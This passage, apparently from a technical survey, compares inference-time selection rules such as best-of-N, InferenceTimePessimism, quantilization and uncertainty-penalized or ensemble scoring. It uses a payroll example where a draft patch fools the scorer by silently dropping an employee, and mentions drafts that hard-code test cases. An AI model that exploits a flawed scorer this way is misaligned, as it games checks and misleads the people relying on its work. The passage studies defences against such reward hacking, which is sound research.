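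When scores are uniform, Best-of-Poisson improves only slightly on ordinary best-of-N. At the KL divergence of best-of-10, it raises the average score from 0.9091 to 0.9095. Its practical advantage is that its parameter μ can take any positive value, so a developer can choose a selection strength between that of one draft and that of two. It offers no extra protection from a bad scorer, because raising μ has much the same effect as raising N.

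### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues use weights that rise in a straight line. Their rule, InferenceTimePessimism, gives candidate y the probability

P(y) · max{(r(y) − t)/β, 0}.

Candidates scoring below the cutoff t get zero weight. The weight of a candidate above t grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds t, and β controls how steeply. The designer chooses β, and t then follows from the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1.

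The algorithm first estimates t from N drafts. It starts with every draft included and computes the t that would make the weights average 1. If any drafts score below t, it removes them and computes t again, repeating until all the remaining drafts score above t.

In the payroll example with β = 0.05, the first attempt gives t = 0.58. Patch A scores 0.55, which is below t, so it drops out, and the second attempt gives t = 0.635. Patch B, the correct one, then gets a weight of (0.80 − 0.635)/0.05 = 3.3, and patch C, which drops an employee, gets a weight of 4.3.

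The second stage is rejection sampling. The algorithm goes through a fresh set of drafts one at a time, accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and returns the first one it accepts. Here it always accepts C, accepts B 77% of the time and never accepts A. This resembles taking the first draft that passes a threshold, except that the algorithm usually rejects drafts just above the threshold. It selects B 95.7% of the time and C 4.3%, for an average true value of 0.74, which is higher than best-of-N achieves with any N.

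If scores run from 0 to R, the largest weight is at most R/β + 1. With β = 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1, weighting makes a candidate at most 11 times as likely. In the example where one draft in a million scores 1 by mistake, this rule selects it about once in 91,000 tasks, while exponential weights with λ = 10 select it about once in 46. Huang and colleagues also point out that rejection sampling with exponential weights can take a number of drafts exponential in R/β, while their rule needs roughly R/β, up to a logarithmic factor.

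### What the pessimism applies to

The rule gives equal weights to two candidates with equal scores, even if one score is much more uncertain than the other. Despite the word "pessimism" in its name, it does not lower any individual score. Penalizing each candidate for its own uncertainty is a separate method.

The caution applies to the distribution as a whole. Take the factor by which a rule changes each candidate's probability, and average it over the candidates the rule selects. If the scorer's mean squared error on ordinary drafts is ε², then its average error on selected candidates is at most

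√(average factor × ε²).

Errors reach this limit when they are largest on exactly the candidates that the rule favours most. InferenceTimePessimism chooses its probabilities to maximise

average score − (β/2) · (average factor − 1),

so it gives up some score to reduce the damage that badly placed errors could do.

This leads to a better guarantee than best-of-N has. Let C again be the coverage coefficient of a better policy π\*, which is this same average factor computed for π\*. With enough drafts, Huang and colleagues bound the loss relative to π\* by a constant times

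√C · ε + β · C + ε²/β.

Raising β makes it harder for the rule to match π\*, which increases the second term, but it also limits the effect of scoring errors, which decreases the third. The best choice is β = ε/√C, which makes all three terms equal. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, they add up to about 0.09, compared with 0.2 for best-of-N at its ideal N, ignoring constants and logarithms in both. A better scorer widens the relative gap. With ε = 0.0001, the bound is about 0.001 for this rule and 0.009 for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues also prove that no rule that works by drawing and scoring candidates can guarantee a loss below a quarter of √C · ε.

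The bound does not get worse as N grows, so a developer can generate as many drafts as the budget allows. But it only guarantees a minimum level of performance, and a system that starts well above that minimum can still decline towards it. A developer also rarely knows C or ε, so has to find β by trial and error.

### The rules at an equal limit

How these rules compare depends on what the designer limits. Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1, so that a single draft averages 0.5. The table first gives each rule a probability cap of 10, and then gives each the same KL divergence as best-of-10:

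| Rule | Average score at a cap of 10 | KL divergence at that cap | Average score at a KL of 1.40 | Cap at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilization | 0.950 | 2.30 | 0.877 | 4.1 |
| Linear weights above a cutoff | 0.933 | 1.80 | 0.901 | 6.7 |
| Best-of-N | 0.909 | 1.40 | 0.909 | 10 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 0.901 | 1.32 | 0.910 | 10.9 |
| Soft best-of-N, very large pool | 0.900 | 1.30 | 0.910 | 11.1 |

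At a cap of 10, quantilization uses q = 0.1. The linear rule uses β = 0.02, which puts its cutoff at 0.8 and gives the top candidate a weight of 0.2/0.02 = 10. Quantilization ranks first, as Taylor proved it must under a fixed cap.

When KL divergence is held equal, the order reverses and quantilization comes last, because KL averages the logarithms of the factors and so differs little between a large factor and a very large one. When the average factor, which Huang and colleagues penalise, is held equal instead, the linear rule comes first. At best-of-10's average factor of 5.3, the linear rule averages 0.916, best-of-10 averages 0.909, and the others average about 0.905.

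So each of these limits suits a different belief about the scorer's errors. A probability cap protects against any rare harm, however large, as long as the base distribution seldom causes it. Limiting the average factor is right for a designer who knows the scorer's mean squared error and nothing else. For KL, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, spell out the corresponding belief, using an earlier result from reinforcement learning. Let Δ(y) be the amount by which the scorer overrates candidate y. Exponential weights give the best worst-case result over all errors for which

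E[exp(λΔ(y))] ≤ 1

in the base distribution. Under this condition, large overratings must be exponentially rare. Heavy-tailed errors violate it, which fits the earlier finding that a KL penalty does not prevent catastrophic Goodhart. When the errors might be of that kind, the first column of the table is the better guide.

### Results with weak and strong scorers

Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on the same questions, language model and four scorers as in their measurements of best-of-N. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and drew smaller pools from these. Each cell below shows the change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy relative to a single answer, first for best-of-8,192 and then for the linear rule:

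| Scorer | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% → +0.9% | −5.6% → −0.7% | +3.3% → +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% → +5.6% | +7.6% → +14.3% | +15.4% → +18.4% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% → +12.0% | +25.4% → +24.5% | +41.7% → +41.5% |
| Armo-RM | +13.1% → +12.4% | +16.2% → +21.1% | +21.7% → +26.7% |

The linear rule helped most clearly on GSM8K with OASST, the weakest scorer, where it removed the whole loss. With Armo-RM, the largest scorer, it did slightly worse than best-of-8,192 on the same questions. The margins of error are about one point for GSM8K and four to six points for the other benchmarks, so most of the remaining differences could be due to chance.

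The comparison is also biased towards the new rule, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192. With OASST, they could have set N to 1 and lost nothing, so the fair margin on GSM8K is at most 0.9 points, about the size of the error. Sriraman and Block (2026) make the same criticism more broadly in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, saying that a well-tuned best-of-N mostly beat the linear rule in those experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of drafts it needed. Block co-wrote both papers.

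The theory partly predicts this, since all three benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong, and in that case a well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal. Huang and colleagues expect a larger advantage on tasks such as judging whole proofs, but did not test any. They did show that the linear rule is safer for a developer who generates thousands of drafts without knowing the N at which best-of-N peaks. On GSM8K with OASST, accuracy kept rising with N under the linear rule but rose and then fell under best-of-N.

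### Choosing the strength with HedgeTune

Every rule here has a setting that someone must choose. HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the N, λ or μ at which average true value stops rising. It needs a sample of candidates with both a score and a measure of true value. A developer might get that measure from a stronger but slower reward model, or from a language model acting as judge.

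HedgeTune converts the scores to percentiles and then computes how average true value would change with a small increase in the setting. For soft best-of-N this has a simple form. If selection probabilities are proportional to exp(λr), then

rate of change of average true value with λ = Cov(true value, r),

where the covariance is taken over the candidates that the rule currently selects. As long as the higher-scoring ones among them tend to be better, raising λ helps. When that relationship disappears, λ is at its best value. For best-of-N, the corresponding condition is

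∫₀¹ V(u) · (1 + N log u) · uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0,

where V(u) is the average true value at percentile u. A standard root-finding method solves this, and HedgeTune rounds the answer to a whole number. One labelled sample is enough to evaluate every possible N, without running the system again for each.

Khalaf and colleagues first tried this in the experiment where they created the decline themselves, using 60,000 responses to a single summarising task. Score and true value were equal except at the top of the ranking. When they reversed the relationship among the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N with the λ chosen by HedgeTune achieved about 10% more true value than best-of-N once N reached roughly 50. The test favoured HedgeTune because the harmful region was large and HedgeTune could learn from exact true values.

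The second experiment used very small scorers trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons. For scorers that made best-of-N's performance rise and then fall as the pool grew, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ reached the peak and stayed there. The benefit, much as with the linear rule, was protection against setting N too high.

HedgeTune assumes that average true value has at most one turning point, but the payroll example with patch D showed that this can be false. A more practical problem is that the labelled sample may contain none of the candidates that matter. A sample of 100 payroll drafts has a 37% chance of missing patch C. True value would then appear to rise with score across the whole range, and HedgeTune would recommend selecting as hard as possible. Finding a disastrous draft that the proposer writes once in 10,000 attempts would take tens of thousands of labels.

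### Staying close to the other drafts

Another family of rules keeps the argmax but adds a bonus for resembling the rest of the pool. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, pick the draft with the highest value of

score + b · (average similarity to all N drafts).

The method converts each draft to a vector that represents its meaning, then measures similarity by comparing the directions of the vectors. When b, the weight on similarity, is 0, the method is the same as best-of-N. When b is very large, it ignores the scores and picks the most typical draft, which translation researchers have long done under the name minimum Bayes risk decoding. The method favors typical drafts on the assumption that a scorer is most likely to be wrong about a draft unlike the others.

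A more obvious choice is to penalise drafts to which the language model assigns low probability, which is what a KL penalty amounts to when the rule outputs a single draft. Jinnai and colleagues found that this mostly did not help. A text's probability depends heavily on its exact wording, so "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" count as unrelated answers. It also depends on length. Among 128 answers to one question about Broadway actors, the penalty ranged from 627 to 5,870, a spread that could easily outweigh the differences in score.

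In the main tests, a large reward model's scores stood in for true value, and the scorers' rankings agreed with them only weakly (correlations of 0.32 to 0.40). The similarity bonus beat best-of-N in most settings. The bonus needs tuning for each scorer and task, though ten examples were enough to find a good b. Comparing every draft with every other also takes a lot of computation for large pools.

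Ichihara and colleagues later found that the gains are usually small. They counted how often each rule's answer beat best-of-128's, so 50% means no difference. Across three datasets and five scorers, the similarity bonus won between 49.0% and 62.2% of the time. Its highest rate was on a harmlessness dataset, with a scorer whose correlation with true value was 0.09. That scorer was so poor that even a random draft won 52.7% of the time. With the most accurate scorer, the bonus won 49.9% of the time on all three datasets.

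A cruder rule, which favours longer answers by subtracting a penalty that shrinks as the number of tokens grows, did about as well. It won between 49.9% and 54.8% of the time. Since another reward model judged the winners, some of this gain may come from both models scoring longer answers higher.

Ichihara and colleagues also tested a randomised rule with a KL penalty, which has the worst-case guarantee described above. It won only 1.4% to 42.3% of the time, often less than a random draft did. They suspect that the scorers' errors were larger than the guarantee allows. But that can't be the whole explanation. With a small enough penalty, the rule turns into best-of-N and should win about half the time, and their search included penalties as small as 0.0001. The low win rates may be due more to the implementation than to exponential weights.

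Neither the bonus nor the length penalty lowers the probability cap below N. They help if bad drafts are unusual in wording or meaning. But a patch that silently skips an employee may look much like one that handles the missing date correctly, in which case similarity would hardly separate them.

### Win rates and adjusting to each prompt

Two 2026 papers revisit the choice between these rules. Sriraman and Block argue that average true reward is often the wrong goal, because for open-ended answers people only say which of two they prefer. They measure a rule by its win rate, the chance that its answer beats a single draft, with ties counting half. They measure the scorer by ε_pw, roughly the share of pairs of ordinary drafts that it puts in a different order than their true values would.

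Judged by win rate, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the linear rule can be arbitrarily worse than the best alternative. Best-of-N still declines if N is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block penalise any probability that exceeds M times the base probability, and show that the best rule is then a random pick from the top 1/M of the base distribution. That is quantilization with q = 1/M, which they reach by a different route from Taylor's. Their bound on its loss in win rate is, up to a constant,

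M · ε_pw + 1/N + (the part of π\* that a cap of M cannot reproduce).

More drafts can only lower this bound. But they expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a developer can tune N, since M needs tuning too.

Win rate is a reasonable measure for a chatbot, but it doesn't reflect how bad a losing answer is. In the payroll example, best-of-10 beats a single draft 76% of the time, although its average true value is lower (0.41 against 0.45). Dropping an employee from the payroll counts as one lost comparison, the same as underpaying someone by a day.

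*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) keeps average true reward as the goal and changes the weights from prompt to prompt. It estimates how closely scores cluster near the maximum from roughly the √N highest scores in the pool. The weights are nearly exponential when high scores are rare, to avoid missing a rare good answer, and move towards linear when many candidates score close to the maximum. The paper calls the second case heavy-tailed, but it is almost the opposite of the heavy tails discussed earlier, where a few scores lie far above the rest.

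Hsu and colleagues tested the rule on the same three benchmarks and four scorers as Huang and colleagues, using three small language models and up to 1,024 drafts. It was more accurate than linear weights and avoided the decline seen with best-of-N. However, the linear weights in their formulas have no cutoff. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, such weights can at most double a candidate's probability, whereas InferenceTimePessimism can be made more selective by adjusting β. If the experiments used the formula as printed, they compared the new rule with a much weaker version of InferenceTimePessimism. Hsu and colleagues also warn that their estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 drafts and that the rule adds more settings to tune.

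## Scoring by a cautious lower bound

Quantilization, soft best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism ignore how uncertain each individual score is. A lower-bound score takes that into account. It subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score, and the selector then picks the highest result:

L(y) = r(y) − λ · u(y).

Here r(y) is the score of candidate y, u(y) is an estimate of how far that score may be off, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

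Suppose one candidate scores 0.90 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another scores 0.95 with an uncertainty of 0.20. Best-of-N picks the second. With λ = 1, the lower bounds are 0.85 and 0.75, so the cautious rule picks the first. The two lower bounds are equal at λ = 1/3, where the difference in penalties (0.15λ) equals the difference in scores (0.05), and the first candidate has the higher bound for any larger λ.

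If both candidates had an uncertainty of 0.20, the lower bounds would be 0.70 and 0.75, and the second would still be chosen. An equal penalty on every candidate never changes the ranking, whatever the value of λ, so it matters only if the system also rejects candidates below a threshold. The method therefore works only if u(y) is larger for candidates whose scores are less accurate.

When it is, the gain can be large. In the payroll example, suppose the critic's uncertainty is 0.05 for patches A and B and 0.20 for the rare patch C. With λ = 1, the selector ranks B above C. With ten drafts, the selected patch has an average true value of 0.95, compared with 0.41 for best-of-10 and 0.98 for a perfect selector. With 100 drafts, the average is almost exactly 1, compared with −2.8 for best-of-100.

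This method also suits a more general case. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that even normally distributed errors can make best-of-N worse than a random pick if the errors vary most for bad candidates. Suppose half of all drafts are worth 1 and have scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the other half are worth 0 and have errors with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-100 picks a worthless draft more than 99% of the time, because a lucky error nearly always lifts at least one of them above every good draft. A selector that knew these standard deviations and used λ = 3 would pick a good draft more than 99% of the time.

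### Why a lower bound limits the loss

Suppose every candidate's true value V(y) is within u(y) of its score, and λ = 1. Then no lower bound exceeds the true value. If ŷ is the selected candidate and y\* is the best one in the pool,

V(ŷ) ≥ L(ŷ) ≥ L(y\*) = r(y\*) − u(y\*) ≥ V(y\*) − 2u(y\*).

The second step holds because ŷ has the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most twice the uncertainty about the best candidate, however large the uncertainty about the others. For best-of-N, the same reasoning gives a limit of u(y\*) + u(ŷ). This limit is much weaker because the candidate with the highest raw score often has a large error.

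In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020), Jin, Yang and Wang proved a result of this kind for offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns how to act from fixed records, such as a hospital's, and cannot try anything new. Suppose doctors gave 10,000 patients a treatment with an average benefit of 0.5, and gave 100 useless treatments to one patient each. Individual results vary with a standard deviation of 1. The best of those 100 single results averages 2.5, so an algorithm that picks the treatment with the highest recorded average will almost always recommend a useless one.

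An average over n patients has a typical error of 1/√n. A penalty of 3.5/√n covers the errors for all 101 treatments at once with 95% probability. The penalty is 0.035 for the common treatment and 3.5 for each of the others, so the rule picks the common treatment more than 99% of the time. If only one patient received the best treatment, the rule would almost certainly miss it. Jin and colleagues call that kind of loss intrinsic uncertainty. They prove that, for a class of linear problems, no algorithm can avoid it and theirs comes close to the best possible guarantee.

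Jin and colleagues' algorithm handles sequences of decisions by working backwards from the last step and subtracting the uncertainty from each action's estimated value. The total loss is at most twice the sum of the uncertainties along the path the best policy would take, so the records only need to cover the actions on that path well. Many algorithms that can experiment add the same quantity as a bonus instead, to encourage trying unfamiliar actions.

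This guarantee depends on two conditions that are hard to meet for a language model's answers. First, the uncertainty estimates must hold for all candidates at once. If each lower bound is right 95% of the time, about five in every 100 candidates will be worth less than their lower bounds, and the selector will tend to pick one of those five. If errors are normally distributed, a penalty of 1.64 standard deviations gives 95% confidence that one candidate's bound holds. For the same confidence that all 100 bounds hold, the penalty must be 3.29 standard deviations, and for 10,000 it must be 4.42.

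Second, the records must give true rewards apart from random variation. Human raters who consistently overrate long answers violate this condition. Collecting more of their ratings reduces the estimated uncertainty but not the bias, so the scorer can be wrong even when its uncertainty penalty is small.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that considers many models of how the world works and updates their probabilities as it observes more. It selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a set level β, such as 95%. It then scores each plan by its lowest expected reward under any of the selected models, which gives a lower bound without subtracting a penalty, and follows the plan with the highest score.

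Such an agent avoids anything new, so it would learn little by itself. It can hand a decision to a mentor, a person or a program known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs and calculates how well the mentor would do. If the mentor's value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance of asking for help falls to zero.

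Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. The probability that the agent itself ever causes a given one for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/(c · w),

where w is the initial probability of the true world model. The factor c compares it with an altered model, which is identical until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, both models fit the observations equally well, so no amount of evidence can rule out the altered one. If β is high enough, the altered model stays among those the agent considers, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero.

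Designers don't have to describe the event or even be able to recognise it. The event only has to be computationally simple enough for the agent's class of models to include the altered version. But the agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, keeping the probability below 1% requires β = 0.9999999.

The result applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent would avoid curing a disease for the first time. It can still improve on its mentor in familiar ways. In one example, the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for complex environments, because considering so many world models takes too much computation.

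### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A practical substitute is to estimate how unfamiliar each answer is to the scorer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does this with a second, smaller network. Each layer of the scorer produces a long list of numbers, called internal features, for each answer. The smaller network learns to predict the features at the tenth layer, using up to 5,000 answers that the proposer wrote to training questions. Nobody has to label those answers as right or wrong.

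At selection time, the penalty is the squared distance between the predicted features and the real ones. The small network predicts well for answers like those it trained on and badly for others. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used similar prediction errors as a "curiosity" bonus, which steers agents towards unfamiliar situations. Yu and colleagues subtract the error instead and call the method caution.

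In their main experiment, the proposer was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, and the scorer was a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The small network trained only on answers to GSM8K, the school-maths benchmark. The tests used new GSM8K questions, the harder MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks from outside mathematics. Each cell shows the highest accuracy for any N from 1 to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

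| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, subtracting the penalty removed most of the decline. It also beat best-of-N using the scorer alone with an ideal N by 3.3 percentage points, whereas InferenceTimePessimism mostly failed to improve on best-of-N with an ideal N. On BigBench-Hard, performance with the penalized score fell much less than with the score alone, but still by 7.5 points.

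Yu and colleagues put scores and penalties on a common scale and varied the penalty's share of the total. On GSM8K, shares of 0.6 to 0.8 worked best. At 0.8, the penalty counted four times as much as the score, so selection depended mainly on familiarity, even though GSM8K was the task that suited the scorer best.

The features that the small network learns to predict matter a great deal. When Yu and colleagues replaced them with the output of a network with random weights, the penalty never raised peak accuracy and raised final accuracy by at most 3.7 points. Networks with the scorer's full architecture predicted the features about twice as accurately as simplified ones but led to slightly worse answers being selected. Yu and colleagues think the full networks had also become good at predicting the features of unfamiliar answers, which would make those answers harder to detect.

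They also prove a theorem for a simplified case, in which drafts are vectors drawn from a normal distribution. True value depends on only some of a draft's features. The scorer judges these features perfectly but adds errors based on the others. The small network trains on answers that vary only in the features that affect true value, so its prediction error measures how far a draft departs from those answers in the other features. With a suitable λ, the method's value stays within a fixed amount of a perfect selector's as N grows, even though the perfect selector's value keeps rising. Best-of-N gets only a fixed fraction of the perfect selector's value, which is 71% when true values and errors vary equally, as in the earlier table of normal errors.

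The theorem assumes that all scoring errors come from unfamiliar features, so it doesn't cover exploits that look ordinary. It also assumes that the training answers differ from the candidates, but in the experiments both came from the same proposer. If a network learned to predict that proposer's answers perfectly, no candidate would count as unfamiliar and every penalty would be zero.

### Why familiarity alone beat the scorer

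On BigBench-Hard, the best results came from ignoring the score and picking the most familiar draft. Among 512 drafts, the most familiar was right 22.1% of the time, while the highest-scoring was right only 1.7% of the time. At N = 1, where every method submits its only draft, accuracy was at most about 17%. A small correction for uncertainty cannot fix a score this unreliable, and a larger one helps mainly by outweighing the score.

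It is less clear what familiarity was measuring. On GSM8K, the proposer usually gets the answer right, so a typical answer is probably correct. That can't be the explanation on BigBench-Hard, where most drafts were wrong and the small network had been trained only on school maths.

Two examples from GSM8K suggest another explanation. The prompt required the final answer to follow four hash signs. Out of 1,000 answers, the scorer ranked a long, wrong one without the hash signs first. The penalty moved it to 996th and moved a short, correct answer with the hash signs from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues say that the scorer rewards length as if it were quality and that the penalty favours answers in the required format. Length may have hurt results further on the harder benchmarks, where the model had to stop after 1,024 tokens, because a scorer that overrates long answers could have picked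 some that were cut off before reaching a conclusion.

If format explains much of the gain, a few lines of code could achieve much of that gain by discarding drafts without the hash signs and picking at random from the rest. Yu and colleagues compared their method with soft best-of-N, Best-of-Poisson and InferenceTimePessimism, but not with a format check or a majority vote. Their results show that the penalty improves selection in this setting, but not that it does so by detecting uncertain scores.

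The setting was also narrow, with one proposer of 3 billion parameters and a weak scorer. Gui and colleagues used a stronger proposer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on GSM8K and MATH-500, and used four reward models to choose among up to 256 answers. When the reward models were given the question and answer as usual, none produced a statistically clear decline in accuracy. A penalty might still have raised accuracy, as it raised peak accuracy on GSM8K with the smaller proposer, but there was no clear decline for it to prevent.

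### Estimating uncertainty from one scorer's training

Training gives a scorer one set of weights, but many other sets would fit the training data almost as well. If those sets would give a candidate very different scores, its score is uncertain. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) estimates this uncertainty with a method called Laplace-LoRA. After ordinary training, the method measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their final values. Weights that can move a long way without hurting the fit are poorly determined, and so are scores that depend on them. The method gives each candidate a variance as well as a score.

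Yang and colleagues tested this on 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. They selected answers with a 70-million-parameter scorer and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true value. Without a penalty for uncertainty, true value eventually fell as N grew. Adding the penalty improved the results considerably. Averaging several scorers also helped, and combining the average with the penalty worked better still.

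They tried penalties based on the standard deviation and on the variance, with similar results. The variance penalty is harsher on the most uncertain candidates. Raising the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.20 makes the standard deviation penalty four times as large and the variance penalty 16 times as large.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a cheaper estimate that works with any trained reward model. Let e be the list of features in the scorer's last layer, just before it turns them into a score. The uncertainty is

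u = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where b is a constant and M adds up the products eeᵀ over all the answers in the scorer's training data, plus a small term that makes M invertible. In the simplest case, where each answer has a single feature and n training answers share it, u shrinks like 1/√n, just like the penalty for a treatment that n patients received. Jin and colleagues use the same formula for linear problems. For a neural network, the proof requires it to be infinitely wide, so the estimate needs testing in practice.

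Zhang and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimate during reinforcement learning, using a 7-billion-parameter scorer and treating a 13-billion-parameter model's scores as the true value. As the language model learned to exploit the scorer, the estimated uncertainty rose along with the gap between score and true value. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter scorers tracked the gap less well, particularly for summaries.

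In a separate test with scorers trained on human preferences, they subtracted the uncertainty from each answer's reward during training. GPT-4 and human judges preferred the resulting summaries 50% of the time and those from ordinary training 30% of the time, with the rest ties. For dialogue, the figures were 33.5% and 27%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that penalising each answer separately is too pessimistic. Suppose one answer would score badly if a certain weight were higher, and another would score badly if it were lower. Penalising them separately means assuming the worst for both, although the weight can't be both higher and lower. Their method, AdvPO, instead looks for the single set of weights that is worst for the model's answers as a whole. In summarising, it beat separate penalties 67% to 30%. However, AdvPO also uses good reference answers during training, and these may account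 for much of its advantage, since it beat a version without them 74% to 17%.

Choosing a better starting model may matter more than choosing among these methods. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several of them, using both Bayesian estimates and ensembles, and finds that the scorer's size and starting model have the greatest effect. Most earlier work started from a general language model, but one already tuned for reward modelling would probably have done better. *RewardUQ* also checks whether the lower bounds hold. If a method gives a lower bound of 70% on how often people will prefer one answer to another, and they prefer it only 60% of the time, the bound is 10 points too high.

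Other recent methods build uncertainty into the scorer's output. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a scorer to predict quantiles of the reward and holds back 20% of the training data to calibrate them. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses a reward model that infers a probability distribution for the reward from a few demonstrations supplied when the model is used.

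A method can pass a calibration test on ordinary answers and still fail when used to select answers. Gui and colleagues point out that with 64 drafts, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. To find out whether the penalty works, a developer therefore has to check the answers the selector picks.

### Unusual successes and familiar exploits

Lower-bound scoring rejects some good candidates because they are unusual. With λ = 1, a candidate with an uncertainty of 0.20 has to outscore one with an uncertainty of 0.05 by more than 0.15. If the scores in the first example were both correct, the selector would lose 0.05 by choosing the safer candidate. Redesigning how the program stores dates might fix the payroll bug better than patch B does, but be unlike anything the critic learned from. As λ grows, the rule comes closer to always picking the most familiar candidate, which is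 a serious drawback for a system meant to find new proofs or designs.

Penalizing uncertain scores may often bring little benefit. Gui and colleagues examined 65 pairings of a task with a reward model, using 32 answers per question. The highest-scoring answers were rarely worse than average, and every such case was in code generation. They recommend checking a labelled sample for this problem and limiting the number of answers per question only where it appears. In tests on held-out data, that check reliably predicted where a limit would help. A developer could use the same check to decide where a penalty is worth trying, though Gui and colleagues did not test one.

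The penalty can also fail in the opposite way, by missing an exploit that looks familiar. Patch C could be such an exploit, since skipping incomplete records is common in ordinary code. If the critic's uncertainty about C were 0.05, the same as for B, the penalty would leave the ranking unchanged and the system would select C exactly as often as best-of-N does. This becomes more likely the more often a proposer writes a certain exploit. If 2% of its answers hard-coded the test cases, a sample of 5,000 would contain about 100 of them, perhaps enough for a small network to assign them low uncertainty.

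Because the selector still takes a maximum, its probability cap is still N, compared with ten for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. The cap of ten holds for any ranking, so a developer can combine the two methods by ranking drafts by their lower bounds and picking at random from the top tenth. Yu and colleagues similarly combined the penalty with InferenceTimePessimism, soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson on GSM8K, and found the combinations about as stable as the penalty alone.

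## Penalising disagreement among several scorers

Another way to find uncertain scores is to train several scorers, called an ensemble, and see where they disagree. Each scorer starts from different random settings or learns from different data. Ideally, they all score ordinary candidates accurately and make different mistakes on strange ones.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose K scorers give candidate y the scores r₁(y) to r_K(y). The selector needs one number per candidate, and researchers have mostly used one of these:

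- the mean, m(y) = [r₁(y) + … + r_K(y)] / K
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the K scores
- the mean minus a penalty, m(y) − λ · v(y), where v(y) is the variance of the K scores and λ sets the weight of the penalty

The selector then picks the candidate with the highest result. The variance penalty is a form of lower-bound scoring that uses disagreement to measure uncertainty. Some researchers subtract the standard deviation instead of the variance.

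Suppose the payroll developer replaces the critic with three new scorers that rate patches from 0 to 10. The proposer has written patches A, B and C, plus patch E, a redesign of date storage that is the best of the four. Patch C fools scorer 1. With λ = 0.5, the results are:

| Patch | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pays some people a day short | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.33 | 5 | 5.22 |
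| B: correct | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7.33 | 7 | 7.22 |
| C: drops the employee | 10 | 6 | 7 | 7.67 | 6 | 6.22 |
| E: correct, unusual design | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7.00 | 4 | 4.67 |

The mean picks patch C, while the minimum and the variance penalty both pick patch B. The mean still includes a third of scorer 1's error. If scorer 1 had given patch C less than 9, the mean would have picked B too. The variance penalty picks B for any λ above 0.125.

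If at least one scorer does not overrate a candidate, the minimum score does not overrate it either. But one harsh scorer can give a good candidate a low rank. Scorer 3 gives patch E, the best patch, a 4 because its design is unfamiliar, so both cautious rules rank it last, below a patch that underpays people.

### Why shared errors set a floor

If all three scorers had overrated patch C, giving it 10, 9 and 10, every rule would have picked it. Their scores would also have differed no more than they did for patch B. So an ensemble's value depends on how often its members make the same mistake.

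Let each scorer's error have variance σ², and let any two scorers' errors have correlation r. The variance of the mean's error is the sum of K variances of σ² and K(K − 1) covariances of rσ², divided by K². This simplifies to

σ² · [r + (1 − r)/K].

Only the second term shrinks as K grows. With r = 0.6 and K = 5, 68% of a single scorer's error variance remains, and adding more scorers cannot bring it below 60%. The typical size of the error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by 18%, compared with 55% for five independent scorers.

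*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies this to best-of-N. If the errors in the mean score are normal with variance V, the expected loss compared with a perfect selector is at most 2√(2V · log N). With V at 68% of its single-scorer value, a system can draw about 870 candidates with the same bound that one scorer gives for 100. With five independent scorers, it could draw ten billion.

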